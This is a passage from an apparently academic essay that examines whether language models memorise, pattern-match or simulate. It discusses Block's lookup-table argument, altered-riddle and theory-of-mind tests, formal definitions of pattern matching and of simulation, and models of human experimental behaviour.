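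But people who test a machine usually want to know what that particular machine is doing, so the size a memorising machine would need matters a great deal to them. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated the physical limits on storing and transmitting information. He concluded, as he put it in the blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), that a memorising machine could pass only Turing tests lasting a few seconds or less.

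Defenders of behavioural definitions might define a system as intelligent only if it replies sensibly without a search that grows exponentially. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on the processing as well as on the replies. He is right, but experimenters can still rely largely on behaviour, because the replies, together with some physics, are good evidence that the processing is not exhaustive lookup. Shieber similarly argues that a Turing test can reveal whether a system meets the extra conditions that critics place on intelligence.

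Suppose, then, that a device names the right square for twenty random strings of two hundred instructions. It cannot contain a complete table. It might store some of the strings and guess the rest, but it would almost never have stored the ones we picked, and a guess is right one time in five. The chance of guessing all twenty is about one in 95 trillion.

The test still doesn't exclude everything we might call lookup. Another device could cut the string into blocks of ten, look up the net shift of each block in a table and add the results. It would need no more entries than the original ring table, yet it could handle two hundred instructions. Block also suggests a hybrid machine with a small store of conversations and a set of tricks like ELIZA's. Since language models can't be literal copies of Block's original machine, the serious question is whether they are something like these hybrids.

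### Altering the problem

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Hans had been responding to tiny, unintentional movements by his questioners. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses the case as a warning for AI research and recommends adapting the methods psychologists use on babies and animals.

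Pfungst kept the sums the same and removed a cue that might have been producing the answers. Researchers do something similar with language models. They can keep a problem's structure and change its surface, for example by turning the ring into five people who pass a parcel round a table. A solver that works from the structure should do as well as before, while one that depends on the familiar wording should do worse. Researchers can also keep the surface and change one decisive detail. If the ring has six squares, RRRLRRRR takes the token to square 0 instead of square 1. A model that relies on the many five-square puzzles in its training data may still answer 1.

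Two studies from Apple made such tests famous. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) changed the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems and found that accuracy usually fell. It fell much further, by up to 65%, when the problems included an irrelevant remark, such as that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. Critics replied that many of the smaller drops were no larger than chance would produce. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) reported that reasoning models failed completely on large enough versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Alex Lawsen and others replied that the models had to write out every move, and that the 32,767 moves needed for fifteen discs exceeded their output limit. They added that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

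The models in both studies are long out of date. Millière and Buckner note that leading models now solve competition problems that require step-by-step proofs, but can still fail on variations of trick questions, such as whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

*The Riddle Riddle*, from June 2026, tests this weakness systematically. Psychologists and computer scientists at Princeton collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, which is possible because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, and the answer is simply that there are four people. The researchers gave each of nine models all 60 items ten times, asking for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 people six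 items each.

| Solver | Correct on original riddles | Correct on altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |

People and models did about equally well overall, but they failed on opposite halves of the test. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from looking for a trick that wasn't there.

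To check how well the models had memorised the original riddles, the researchers also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to reproduce the rest exactly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that memorised text affected the answers, which accuracy on the original riddles alone would not have shown.

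The riddle result is weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion, that models respond to how a problem looks and do not evaluate its content. On average, models gave trick answers to 82.7% of the original riddles but only 49.7% of the altered ones. The two versions looked almost the same, so the content must have made some difference. Remembering a riddle also doesn't force a model to repeat its solution, since Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but gave trick answers to only about 3% of the altered ones, against Claude's 78% or so.

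The test conditions also limit what we can conclude. None of the models reasoned at length before answering, while the people had as much time as they liked. The researchers also excluded trials in which people already knew the riddle, so they compared models that had often memorised the originals with people who had not. The results therefore don't show how often people who knew a riddle by heart would make the same mistake.

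### Same answers or same computation?

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, found a similar dispute over "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. In a standard test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and the model has to say what she believes is in it. GPT-3.5 and several other models correctly answered chocolate. When researchers made the bag transparent, the models still said Sam would believe it contained chocolate.

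Hu and colleagues argue that people draw opposite conclusions from such results because some are asking whether a model gives the same answers as humans, while others are asking whether it reaches them by the same computation. Most of the favourable studies address the first question, and most of the studies that use altered problems address the second, so both sides can be right. Hu and colleagues think the second matters more. They imagine an engineer who hears that children show self-recognition by touching a red dot on their forehead when they see it in a mirror. The engineer then programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the test, but that wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

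A failure can also be misleading. A model that gets the transparent bag wrong may be unable to reason about beliefs, or it may not have connected "transparent" with being able to see inside. People also do worse on these altered problems, though not as badly as the models in those experiments. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring people's performance instead of assuming it is perfect, and adding control questions for the other abilities a problem requires.

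Altered problems also stop being informative once developers have seen them. Hu and colleagues call this "training away", and illustrate it with a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Whenever it fails, it adds the problem and the correct product to the table, so its scores keep rising although its method never changes. If next year's models solve all 30 altered riddles, they may be reading riddles more carefully, or the riddles may have been in their training data. Testing them on new riddles would help show which. Random strings of two hundred instructions avoid this difficulty because there are too many to train on them all.

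A more general remedy is to test whether a system can apply a principle to a new kind of case. Hu and colleagues describe a benchmark called AGENT, in which a system might learn from scenes where a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, and then have to predict what the character will do when a barrier has a hole in it. Success would suggest that the system has learned something about saving effort, not just about bridges. But to find out whether it computes as people do, we would also need to know how people make these predictions, and psychologists disagree. People may apply a theory of how minds work, imagine what they would do themselves, or respond directly to visible cues.

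### A proof that no one had written

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the result with separate computer checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

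Claude can't have retrieved this proof from its training data, because nobody had proved the conjecture before. Block's complaint about his machine doesn't apply either, since no programmer had thought of the proof and stored it. Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Blind guessing can't have produced a text this long. The result therefore refutes the crudest deflationary view, that a model can only repeat answers people have already written down.

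Lean's certificate doesn't show how Claude found the proof, because Lean can check a proof without any information about where it came from. Claude may have used general procedures for reasoning about mathematical structure, it may have combined a very large number of familiar techniques and discarded the combinations that didn't work, or it may have done some of both.

Someone who holds that models succeed only close to their training examples could reply that the proof is close to those examples, because its techniques resemble ones in published mathematics. That may be true, but this version of the claim no longer predicts that models will fail on famous unsolved problems, and such predictions made the claim interesting.

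### Can we simply see that a model understands?

We don't examine people's neurons before deciding that they have understood a question. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that we don't need to examine a language model's internals either. They start from the ordinary observation that when we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and tells us it is Paris. They infer from this that ChatGPT has beliefs and intentions, extend the inference to knowledge, goals and reasoning, and conclude that it is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

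Block's machine doesn't refute this argument, because Cappelen and Dever offer behaviour as evidence of a mind, not as a definition of one. Finding Jones standing over a corpse with a knife is strong evidence that he is the murderer, and the mere possibility of an innocent explanation doesn't weaken it. A sceptic would have to name something that Block's machine lacks, show that minds need it, and show that language models lack it too.

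Cappelen and Dever trust the original observation because they think people are extremely good at detecting minds, and would put our accuracy well above 99%. We hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinking being, or a colleague for a mindless object. Some people may have believed that ELIZA had a mind, but only briefly.

Nearly all of these cases were easy, because until recently almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. A cashier who has accepted a million genuine banknotes has made no mistakes, but that record doesn't show that the cashier could spot a forgery. In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever consider whether we might really be good at recognising people, who happen to have minds, in which case we shouldn't expect to be reliable about other things. They answer that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very different bodies. This shows that we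 are willing to make such judgments, but not that they would be correct. Language models are also an especially hard case, because developers train them on human writing to produce the kind of text that people would produce, so the usual signs of a mind appear whether or not the model has one.

Given this objection, our success with people and refrigerators gives us much less reason for confidence about chatbots, though the objection doesn't show that language models have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever also stress that their conclusions don't depend on the details of a model's inner workings. So even if they are right, a model that follows general procedures and one that relies on an enormous stock of patterns could both count as answering our question.

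### What right answers leave open

Right answers alone don't show which procedure a model used, because any set of them fits more than one. *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that learns that [1, 2] becomes [2, 4] and [3, 4] becomes [6, 8], then correctly turns [5, 6] into [10, 12]. The system may have learned to double each number, or fitted a complicated formula that happens to agree with doubling in these cases. The benchmark asks models to work out new abstract rules from examples like these. The best model got 39.8% right on a sample of the tasks, compared with 68.5% for people, which suggests that the models often failed to find any suitable rule.

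More examples would expose most of the complicated formulas, but they would never distinguish a system that multiplies each number by two from one that adds each number to itself, because both give the same answer for every number. Ma and colleagues also ask the models to state their rules and have another language model judge those rules, but a stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer.

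Timing can sometimes tell two methods apart when their answers don't. For a hundred instructions, the step tracker needs a hundred updates, one after another, while the block adder needs only seven rounds of addition. But timing can also mislead. McDermott points out that a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so he has the lookup table store a delay with each reply. A language model's timing reveals little in any case, because the network puts every token through the same layers whether the problem is easy or hard.

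If we test a device on enough new problems, we can be practically certain that it isn't reciting whole answers or guessing, and we can often show that it doesn't depend on particular wording. But we can't find out which of several general methods it uses, or how much lookup the method includes, because the step tracker, the block adder and the device that looks up blocks of ten instructions all give the same answer to any given string, however long.

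## Can pattern matching be defined exactly?

We can learn more from a system's answers if we know which examples it trained on. We can then ask which new inputs it could handle just by relating them to those examples, and check whether it also handles others. This requires an exact definition of what "relating" allows.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

The sceptics' claim that language models only interpolate is no more exact than its measure of closeness to the training examples. The usual mathematical definition of interpolation is a poor guide to where models fail.

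In that version, each example is a list of numbers, treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The convex hull of the training examples is the smallest region that contains them all and has no dents or holes. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction counts as interpolation if the new point is inside the hull, and as extrapolation otherwise.

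Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data when the data have more than about 100 dimensions. They cited a theorem that, for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new point is likely to land inside the hull only if the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. For 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion points, and even a tiny colour photograph has thousands of dimensions. Image classifiers do well anyway, so they concluded that extrapolation in this sense doesn't predict failure.

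They also tried using a trained network's activations instead of the pixels. With ten randomly chosen activations per photograph, 90% of the test images in a standard collection were inside the hull, but with thirty, only 1% were. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the activations in a network's last hidden layer vary in only a few independent ways, and that most test examples are inside the hull when described by those few variables. But Bonnasse-Gahot also concluded that the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion.

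In the ring task, whether a new string counts as interpolation or extrapolation depends on how we describe it. If we write L as −1 and R as +1, every string of ten instructions is a corner of a ten-dimensional cube. No corner lies inside the convex hull of the others, so every new string counts as extrapolation. We could instead do most of the task for the learner by describing each string with a single number, its Rs minus its Ls. Almost every new string then falls between strings that the learner has seen and counts as interpolation.

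### Fragments that can replace each other

Chang and colleagues define pattern matching without using distances. Under their definition, a learner can treat two fragments of input as interchangeable if swapping one for the other has never changed the answer. The definition applies to tasks in which all inputs have the same number of tokens and each input has exactly one correct answer, which is a single token.

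Choose some of the positions in the input, but not all of them, and take two fragments that could fill those positions. The fragments are "functionally k-equivalent" if the training examples meet two conditions:

- At least k pairs of examples are identical except that one has the first fragment in the chosen positions and the other has the second.
- In every such pair, both examples have the same answer.

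The number k sets the strength of the evidence, so at k = 1 a single matching pair is enough.

In Chang and colleagues' substitution graph, every possible input is a point, and a line joins two inputs if we can turn one into the other by swapping equivalent fragments. The "k-coverage" consists of the training examples and every input that we can reach from one of them along these lines, in any number of steps. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation by such swaps. A system that does nothing else can't be reliable outside the coverage, whatever its architecture, because the coverage depends only on the examples and on k.

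We can work through a small case on the ring. Suppose that every string has three instructions. The first two take the token to some square, and the third moves it on from there. The learner sees four strings:

| Training string | Final square |
|---|---|
| LRR | 1 |
| RLR | 1 |
| LRL | 4 |
| RRR | 3 |

LRR and RLR differ only in their first two instructions and have the same answer. At k = 1, this makes LR and RL equivalent in the first two positions. The unseen string RLL is inside the coverage because the learner has seen LRL and can swap LR for RL. It can then correctly conclude that RLL ends on square 4, as LRL does.

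The unseen string RRL is outside it. The only equivalence in these examples is between LR and RL at the start of a string, and RRL starts with RR. The definition doesn't extend that equivalence to the last two positions, though a person would probably notice that swapping the last two instructions turns RRL into RLR, which is in the table. At k = 2, even RLL is outside, because the examples contain only one matching pair for LR and RL.

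### What small models learned

Chang and colleagues tested the definition on tasks built from random tables, so that models would have little to rely on except interchangeable fragments. In their two-step task, one table maps the first two tokens to an intermediate token, and another maps that intermediate token and the third input token to the answer. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, each table has 2,500 entries. The training examples contain the three input tokens and the answer, but not the intermediate token.

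The researchers kept 30% of each table's entries out of training. One set of test inputs combined entries from training in new ways, and another required at least one held-out entry. The main model, which they trained from scratch, had 96 million parameters and the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

With 5,000 training examples, all the test inputs that used familiar entries were already inside the coverage at k = 1. This would have been enough data if the model needed only one matching pair, but even 10,000 examples were too few. The researchers sorted the test inputs by the largest k at which each was still inside the coverage. The model soon learned to answer inputs with high values, but it still did worse on those with low values after long training. It suddenly reached complete success on these inputs at about 20,000 examples.

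A single matching pair can be a coincidence, which is one reason to want more than one. In a random table with 50 possible answers, two different intermediate tokens will give the same answer for a particular third token about once in 50 times, but for two particular third tokens only about once in 2,500. However, fragments with more matching pairs have usually appeared more often in training, so familiarity may account for part of the effect.

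Accuracy on inputs outside the coverage stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training lasted. This fits the definition, but it is weak evidence about the model, because a person couldn't work out a missing entry in a random table either.

### How many examples does it take?

Chang and colleagues also proved how many examples a pattern matcher needs for the two-step task. With n tokens, there are n³ possible inputs. Leaving aside slowly growing factors, the learner needs about nᶜ examples to cover all new combinations of familiar entries, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k. The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. They showed that when k is at least 2, there are two-step tasks on which a learner with fewer examples will almost certainly fail.

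A rough argument shows where the exponent comes from. There are n² possible opening pairs of tokens and n intermediate tokens, so about n pairs lead to each intermediate token. If the learner sees N examples, it sees any particular input with probability p of about N/n³. It has therefore seen two such pairs with the same third token about np² times. When that number is small, the chance of at least k matches is roughly (np²)ᵏ. Each pair has about n possible partners and needs to match at least one, so n(np²)ᵏ has to be about 1 or more. Solving for N gives the exponent in the theorem. (In random graphs of this kind, once no pair is isolated, the whole group is almost always connected.)

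The theorem doesn't determine which k a network will use, so it predicts a range of exponents from 2 to 2.5. To compare this with real networks, the researchers looked for the smallest training set that let a model reach 99% accuracy on new combinations within 100 passes through the data after mastering the training examples. The measured exponents were 2.13, 2.26 and 2.28 for GPT-2 models with 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion parameters. At an exponent of 2.26, doubling the number of tokens means that the model needs almost five times as many examples. Mamba, which has a different architecture, also fell within the predicted range. Making the model more than twenty times larger hardly changed the exponent, which suggests that the data mattered more than the size of the network.

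### When one token acts in two ways

In another task, the second token helps determine the intermediate token and also affects the next step directly. On the ring, this would be like a rule that the third instruction counts double whenever the second is R. LR and RL both still lead back to square 0, but they are no longer interchangeable, because LRR now ends on square 2 and RLR on square 1. Two fragments that lead to the same intermediate state can replace each other only if they also share the second token, so each equivalence covers far fewer inputs.

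Chang and colleagues predicted that models would struggle here, and the models failed even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations of familiar entries. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better. One model reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but its activations still represented the same intermediate token differently depending on the second token.

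Chang and colleagues regard these separate representations as a structural weakness of pattern matching. But with random tables, it isn't clear that a model would gain anything by merging them, because the entry for an intermediate token and one second token gives no information about the entry for the same intermediate token and a different second token.

Training models to write the intermediate tokens before the answer helped in part. The exponent for a three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and tasks with two, three and five steps needed similar amounts of data. Writing each result down turns one long problem into a series of short ones. When a token acted in two ways, however, models still fell short of perfect accuracy, even with enough data for the ordinary two-step task.

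### An internal variable inside a pattern matcher

A system that matches patterns can have internal states that correspond to the stages of the process, although many people assume it can't. In the successful two-step models, activations had formed clusters by the time the model had processed the second token, with one cluster for each intermediate token. All the opening pairs that led to the same intermediate token produced similar activations, and the clusters were tighter where the training examples contained more evidence that the pairs were equivalent.

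When the researchers replaced the activations in these clusters with those from an input that had a different intermediate token, the model shifted towards the answer for that input. The model was functionally simulating a two-step process, since its internal states changed in step with the stages of the process and drove the output. Yet it was also pattern matching as Chang and colleagues define it.

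Researchers could easily have missed the clusters. The logit lens, a common technique that translates a model's activations into the tokens they most resemble, showed nothing recognisable because training had never connected the intermediate state with a written token. The technique did reveal the intermediate token in a variant where both steps used the same table and training included the first step on its own.

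It makes sense that swapping fragments would lead to internal states like these. On the ring, two opening strings are interchangeable, whatever follows them, exactly when they leave the token on the same square. A learner that sorted openings into interchangeable groups would therefore form five groups, one for each square. Automata theory defines a machine's states in essentially this way. With enough evidence, this kind of pattern matching can amount to discovering the states of the process.

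### Success outside the coverage

If a model succeeds outside the coverage, it must be doing something other than swapping fragments. Chang and colleagues describe two possibilities, but don't claim that the list is complete. Property-based generalisation uses a general fact about an operation, for example that the order of its inputs doesn't matter or that one of them never affects the result. Shared-operator generalisation reuses an operation in different places, as when a person adds the tens in the same way as the units.

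Two kinds of learner could give the right answer for RRL. One that had learned that order never matters on the ring would infer that RRL ends where LRR does. Another, which treated instructions the same way wherever they occur, could apply the swap between LR and RL to the last two positions.

But neither of these learners has to follow the token. The string LLL is a clearer example because it is also outside the coverage and no training string contains three Ls. A learner might notice that swapping the Ls and Rs mirrors the walk. RRR ends three squares forward, so LLL must end three squares back, on square 2. The learner gets the right answer without any internal state that corresponds to the token being on square 4 and then square 3.

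Success inside the coverage is also ambiguous, because the step tracker gets RLL right without comparing strings. We can therefore use the definition to limit what pure pattern matching can achieve, but not to determine how a system produced a particular right answer.

### When is a problem really new?

Chang and colleagues use equivalence between fragments of input within one task. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) instead uses equivalence between chains of operations, such as sorting a string of letters and then keeping only the vowels. Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on some chains and tested them on others.

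When the operations were random one-to-one substitutions of letters, models that had seen only the final results got none of the new chains right, even chains of two operations. They became nearly perfect when the researchers padded the chains with steps that do nothing. The chains "A, nothing, B" and "A, B, nothing" have the same effect, so a new chain was often equivalent to one from training. Models that had also learned to write out intermediate results did well on new chains with or without the padding, as long as the number of real operations stayed the same.

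Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a chain should count as unseen only if its overall effect is new. This is a sensible warning for people who design tests, but a problem can be new in other ways. On the ring, there are only five possible effects, because every string moves the token forward by 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 squares. By Pruthi and colleagues' standard, a string of two hundred instructions isn't new to a learner that has already seen all five effects in short strings. Yet the lookup table fails on it, because the whole task is to work out which of the five effects the string has.

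Researchers also have to decide how similar two effects must be to count as the same. In one experiment, Pruthi and colleagues tried to remove all equivalent chains from the test. The models got about 4% of the answers right when chains counted as equivalent if they agreed on at least 1% of inputs, and 84% when the threshold was 95% agreement, which left many partly similar chains in the test. The choice of threshold therefore largely determined how well the models seemed to generalise.

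Pruthi and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama3-8B, a relatively small pretrained language model. Further training on some programs made it much better at predicting the output of other programs that do the same jobs, but only slightly better at predicting the output of programs that do new jobs. They don't claim that equivalence is the only cause, since they couldn't control all the ways in which real programs differ.

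### From small tasks to chatbots

Chang and colleagues studied only artificial tasks with fixed-length inputs, and the definition would be very hard to apply to a chatbot. The substitution graph has 125,000 points for three-token inputs made from 50 tokens, but it would have about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ for thousand-token prompts made from a vocabulary of 50,000. Most prompts also have more than one good reply, so it isn't clear when two examples would count as having the same answer.

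Even if someone could calculate the coverage, it might not match what sceptics mean by "pattern matching". Two examples provide evidence of equivalence only if they are identical outside the chosen positions, and long passages of ordinary text almost never are. Most of a chatbot's useful answers would therefore probably fall outside the coverage and not count as pattern matching, including the translations of nonsense words that Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas present as an achievement of pattern matching. We could relax the definition by ignoring parts of the text that don't affect the answer, but learning which parts don't matter is property-based generalisation, which Chang and colleagues separate from pattern matching.

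They suggest that the definition can also explain some known failures of language models. For instance, models that had learned "B is a parent of A" often failed to infer "A is a child of B". Examples of the first form don't show that any fragments are interchangeable in the second, so a pure pattern matcher would fail in the same way. This explanation is plausible, but without a calculation of the coverage it is an interpretation made after the fact, whereas in the artificial tasks the definition yielded predictions in advance.

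### Particular contents and general procedures

Shea (2023), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, precisely distinguishes steps tied to particular contents from procedures that work for any content. The distinction depends on how a system processes what it represents, not on which examples it has seen. A step is content-specific if it is reliable only because of the particular things its input and output represent. The step from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is non-content-specific, because it would work just as well for robins. Shea suggests this is one way to make the difference between rules and associations precise.

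The answer depends on the level of description. Every neural network multiplies and adds in the same way whatever its input means, so at that level all its steps are general. Shea therefore applies the distinction between content-specific and general steps to whole patterns of activation and what they represent. At this level, going from a picture of a train to the label "train" is content-specific, because that step doesn't help identify pictures of cherries. Researchers have to find out whether a particular network also uses general procedures. Millière and Buckner cite a small transformer that learned to follow variables through computer programs in the same way whatever their names and values.

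Shea's criterion and the definition by coverage classify the random tables the same way, since a model has to learn each entry separately. But they classify the original step tracker differently. Its rule "on square 4, R leads to 0" is right only because of what those symbols stand for, so each of its moves is content-specific by Shea's definition. Yet the tracker handles RRL and LLL as easily as RLL, so it isn't limited to swapping fragments of the four training strings.

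They also disagree about systems that work from stored examples. Shea discusses programs that learn video games by recording past situations and the rewards that followed. In a new situation, such a program finds the most similar ones in its memory and averages the rewards that followed each possible action. Many sceptics would call this a perfect example of pattern matching, but Shea counts the comparison as non-content-specific because the program compares any two situations in the same way.

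The same is true of a program that applied Chang and colleagues' definition literally, by searching its training examples for interchangeable fragments and swapping them. By their definition it would be a pure pattern matcher, unable to go beyond the coverage. But it would follow the same procedure whatever the fragments were about, so by Shea's criterion it would belong with the inference about sparrows.

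## Can simulation be defined by what an observer sees?

Chang and colleagues define pattern matching by what a system could work out from its training examples. Simulation could be defined just as exactly, without reference to how the system works, by comparing its output with what an observer expects of the thing it imitates. This idea grew out of a popular view of chatbots, that a language model is a machine for producing personas.

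### Models and their characters

"Simulators", a 2022 LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, treated a language model as a simulator, distinct from the characters that appear in its text. "Role play with large language models" (Shanahan et al., 2023) refined the idea, and "Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models" (Milička, 2024) builds on both. On this view, even the helpful assistant that most people talk to is one of many characters the model could produce.

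This affects how we should read test results. According to Milička, saying that language models can do something means that someone has found a character that can do it, and saying that they cannot means only that nobody has found one yet. For example, a model playing a four-year-old may lose track after three moves in the ring task but solve it when playing a mathematician. This is a useful warning against generalising from one prompt. Taken literally, though, Milička's interpretation would make it impossible to show that a model lacks an ability, because there is always another character to try.

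Milička also makes the bolder claim that a perfect predictor of text would simulate everything that shaped it, including the writer's mind, and thinks that current models already simulate many of these processes. But a convincing character doesn't show that they do, because the network could have produced the text in another way.

### Four roles and one condition

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, turns the simulator view into a formal definition with four roles:

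- The referent is the target of the simulation, which may be real or abstract.
- The simulator is the system that does the simulating, such as a language model.
- The observer uses the simulator and interprets its output.
- The simulacrum is the likeness of the referent that appears to the observer if the simulation succeeds.

The observer has a causal model of the referent, which consists of some variables and rules for how they affect one another. Simmons's hypothesis is that a system simulates a referent for an observer if the observer's model of the referent is a causal abstraction of the system. Roughly, the observer's model must also be a correct, simplified description of the system, once the observer has translated between the two. Simmons doesn't argue for the hypothesis, but shows how to apply it. The condition is:

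M_O(Pr_O) = τ(M_L(Pr_L))

The left side is the probability of each outcome according to the observer's model of the referent. On the right, M_L(Pr_L) is the probability of each output from the language model, given the prompts the observer is likely to use. The observer uses the function τ (tau) to translate outputs into outcomes. The simulation succeeds if the two sides are equal.

### Tossing a coin with a language model

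In Simmons's example, the observer thinks of a coin as in one of two states before it lands, one that causes heads and one that causes tails. The states are equally likely, so heads and tails each have a probability of 0.5. The observer knows three prompts, "flip a coin", "toss a coin" and "simulate a coin", and uses each a third of the time. The observer translates "Heads" as heads and "Tails" as tails.

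Suppose that, for all three prompts, a model gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. If the program that picks the next token always takes the most likely one, it will print "Heads" every time, and the simulation fails completely. If it samples according to the probabilities, each probability will be off by only 0.01. That still fails the exact condition, but Simmons also defines approximate simulation, which allows a difference smaller than a chosen limit. The model passes with a limit of 0.02 but not with 0.005.

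Now suppose the model gives each word a probability of 0.5 and the program picks at random. The overall probability of "Heads" is ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ½ = ½, and the same goes for "Tails". Both match the observer's model, so the language model simulates a fair coin for this observer.

Another model might print "H" and "T" equally often. It fails to simulate a coin for this observer, who has no translation for those tokens, but succeeds for anyone who reads them as heads and tails. Whether a system simulates something can therefore depend on the observer. Simmons also cites researchers' disagreement about what language models simulate, but this is weaker evidence because people also disagree about many things that don't depend on the observer.

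### What passes the test

Simmons describes the language model using only the prompt, the random numbers that help pick tokens, and the output tokens, without the network's activations. A table that listed the three prompts and gave "Heads" and "Tails" a probability of 0.5 for each would therefore pass the test just as the network does.

A device can meet the condition even if it responds wrongly to particular prompts, because the condition combines the outputs for all the prompts before comparing them with the referent. For example, a model might always answer "Heads" to "flip a coin" and "Tails" to "toss a coin", and pick at random when asked to "simulate a coin". If the three prompts are equally likely, its overall probability of "Heads" is ⅓ + 0 + ⅙, which is again ½.

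In the ring example with two instructions, RR moves the token to square 2, LL moves it to square 3, and RL and LR return it to square 0. If an observer picks these strings at random and looks only at the final square, the result should be 0 half the time and 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each. A device that ignored the instructions and printed squares at random in those proportions would meet the condition, even though it would name the wrong square five times in eight.

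We could repair this by comparing the two sides separately for each string. The random device would then fail, but the lookup table, the step tracker and the block adder would all pass on strings of up to ten instructions. The step tracker goes through the token's positions, but this doesn't count in its favor because the observer doesn't see them. If we had the tracker print every position for the observer, a table that stored whole walks could do the same.

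So the definition captures successful imitation, not functional simulation. Simmons may be content with that, since the paper treats simulation and implementation as different relations from the start. Two of its aims are to make precise the idea that language models play roles and to give a formal basis to the statistical tests researchers use to compare a model's answers with people's. It doesn't matter for either aim if the perfect imitator is a lookup table.

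Simmons's framework also allows for interventions on the referent, though the worked example leaves them out. Instead of tossing the coin, someone could place it heads up. The observer would then be certain of heads, and would need a new prompt describing what had happened. If the language model's output changed to "Heads", and to "Tails" when the coin was placed the other way up, the model would have captured something about what makes a coin land as it does, and not just how often each side comes up.

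We would again have to check each intervention separately, because Simmons's formula averages over interventions as well as prompts. A model that always gave the opposite answer would pass if the observer placed the coin heads up and tails up equally often. Separate checks would catch that model, but not a lookup table with two more rows. To exclude the table, we would have to apply causal abstraction to the network's activations as well as its output.

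### A model of people in experiments

Psychologists face a practical version of Simmons's question when they consider replacing human participants with language models. The best-known attempt is Centaur. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur as able to "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

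Binz and colleagues began with Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They trained the model only to predict the people's responses, not the rest of the text, and kept back the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

Their measure of success is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice a person made. Lower is better, and guessing blindly between two options scores 0.69. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of about 64%, and 0.56 to about 57%. Scores in different rows of this table aren't comparable because the tasks differ.

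| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the further training | 1.65 | 1.92 | none tested |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments where they were compared. Given the results in the lower rows of the table, it is hard to argue that Centaur had merely memorised particular people or stories.

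### Predicting a choice and producing a whole run

In these tests, Centaur saw everything a person had done so far and predicted the next choice. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that a model can predict choices well and still be a poor stand-in for a person. Suppose someone plays two slot machines, and halfway through the better machine becomes the worse one. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right most of the time, because people mostly stay with one machine and then switch to the other. But if the model plays by itself, it will never switch.

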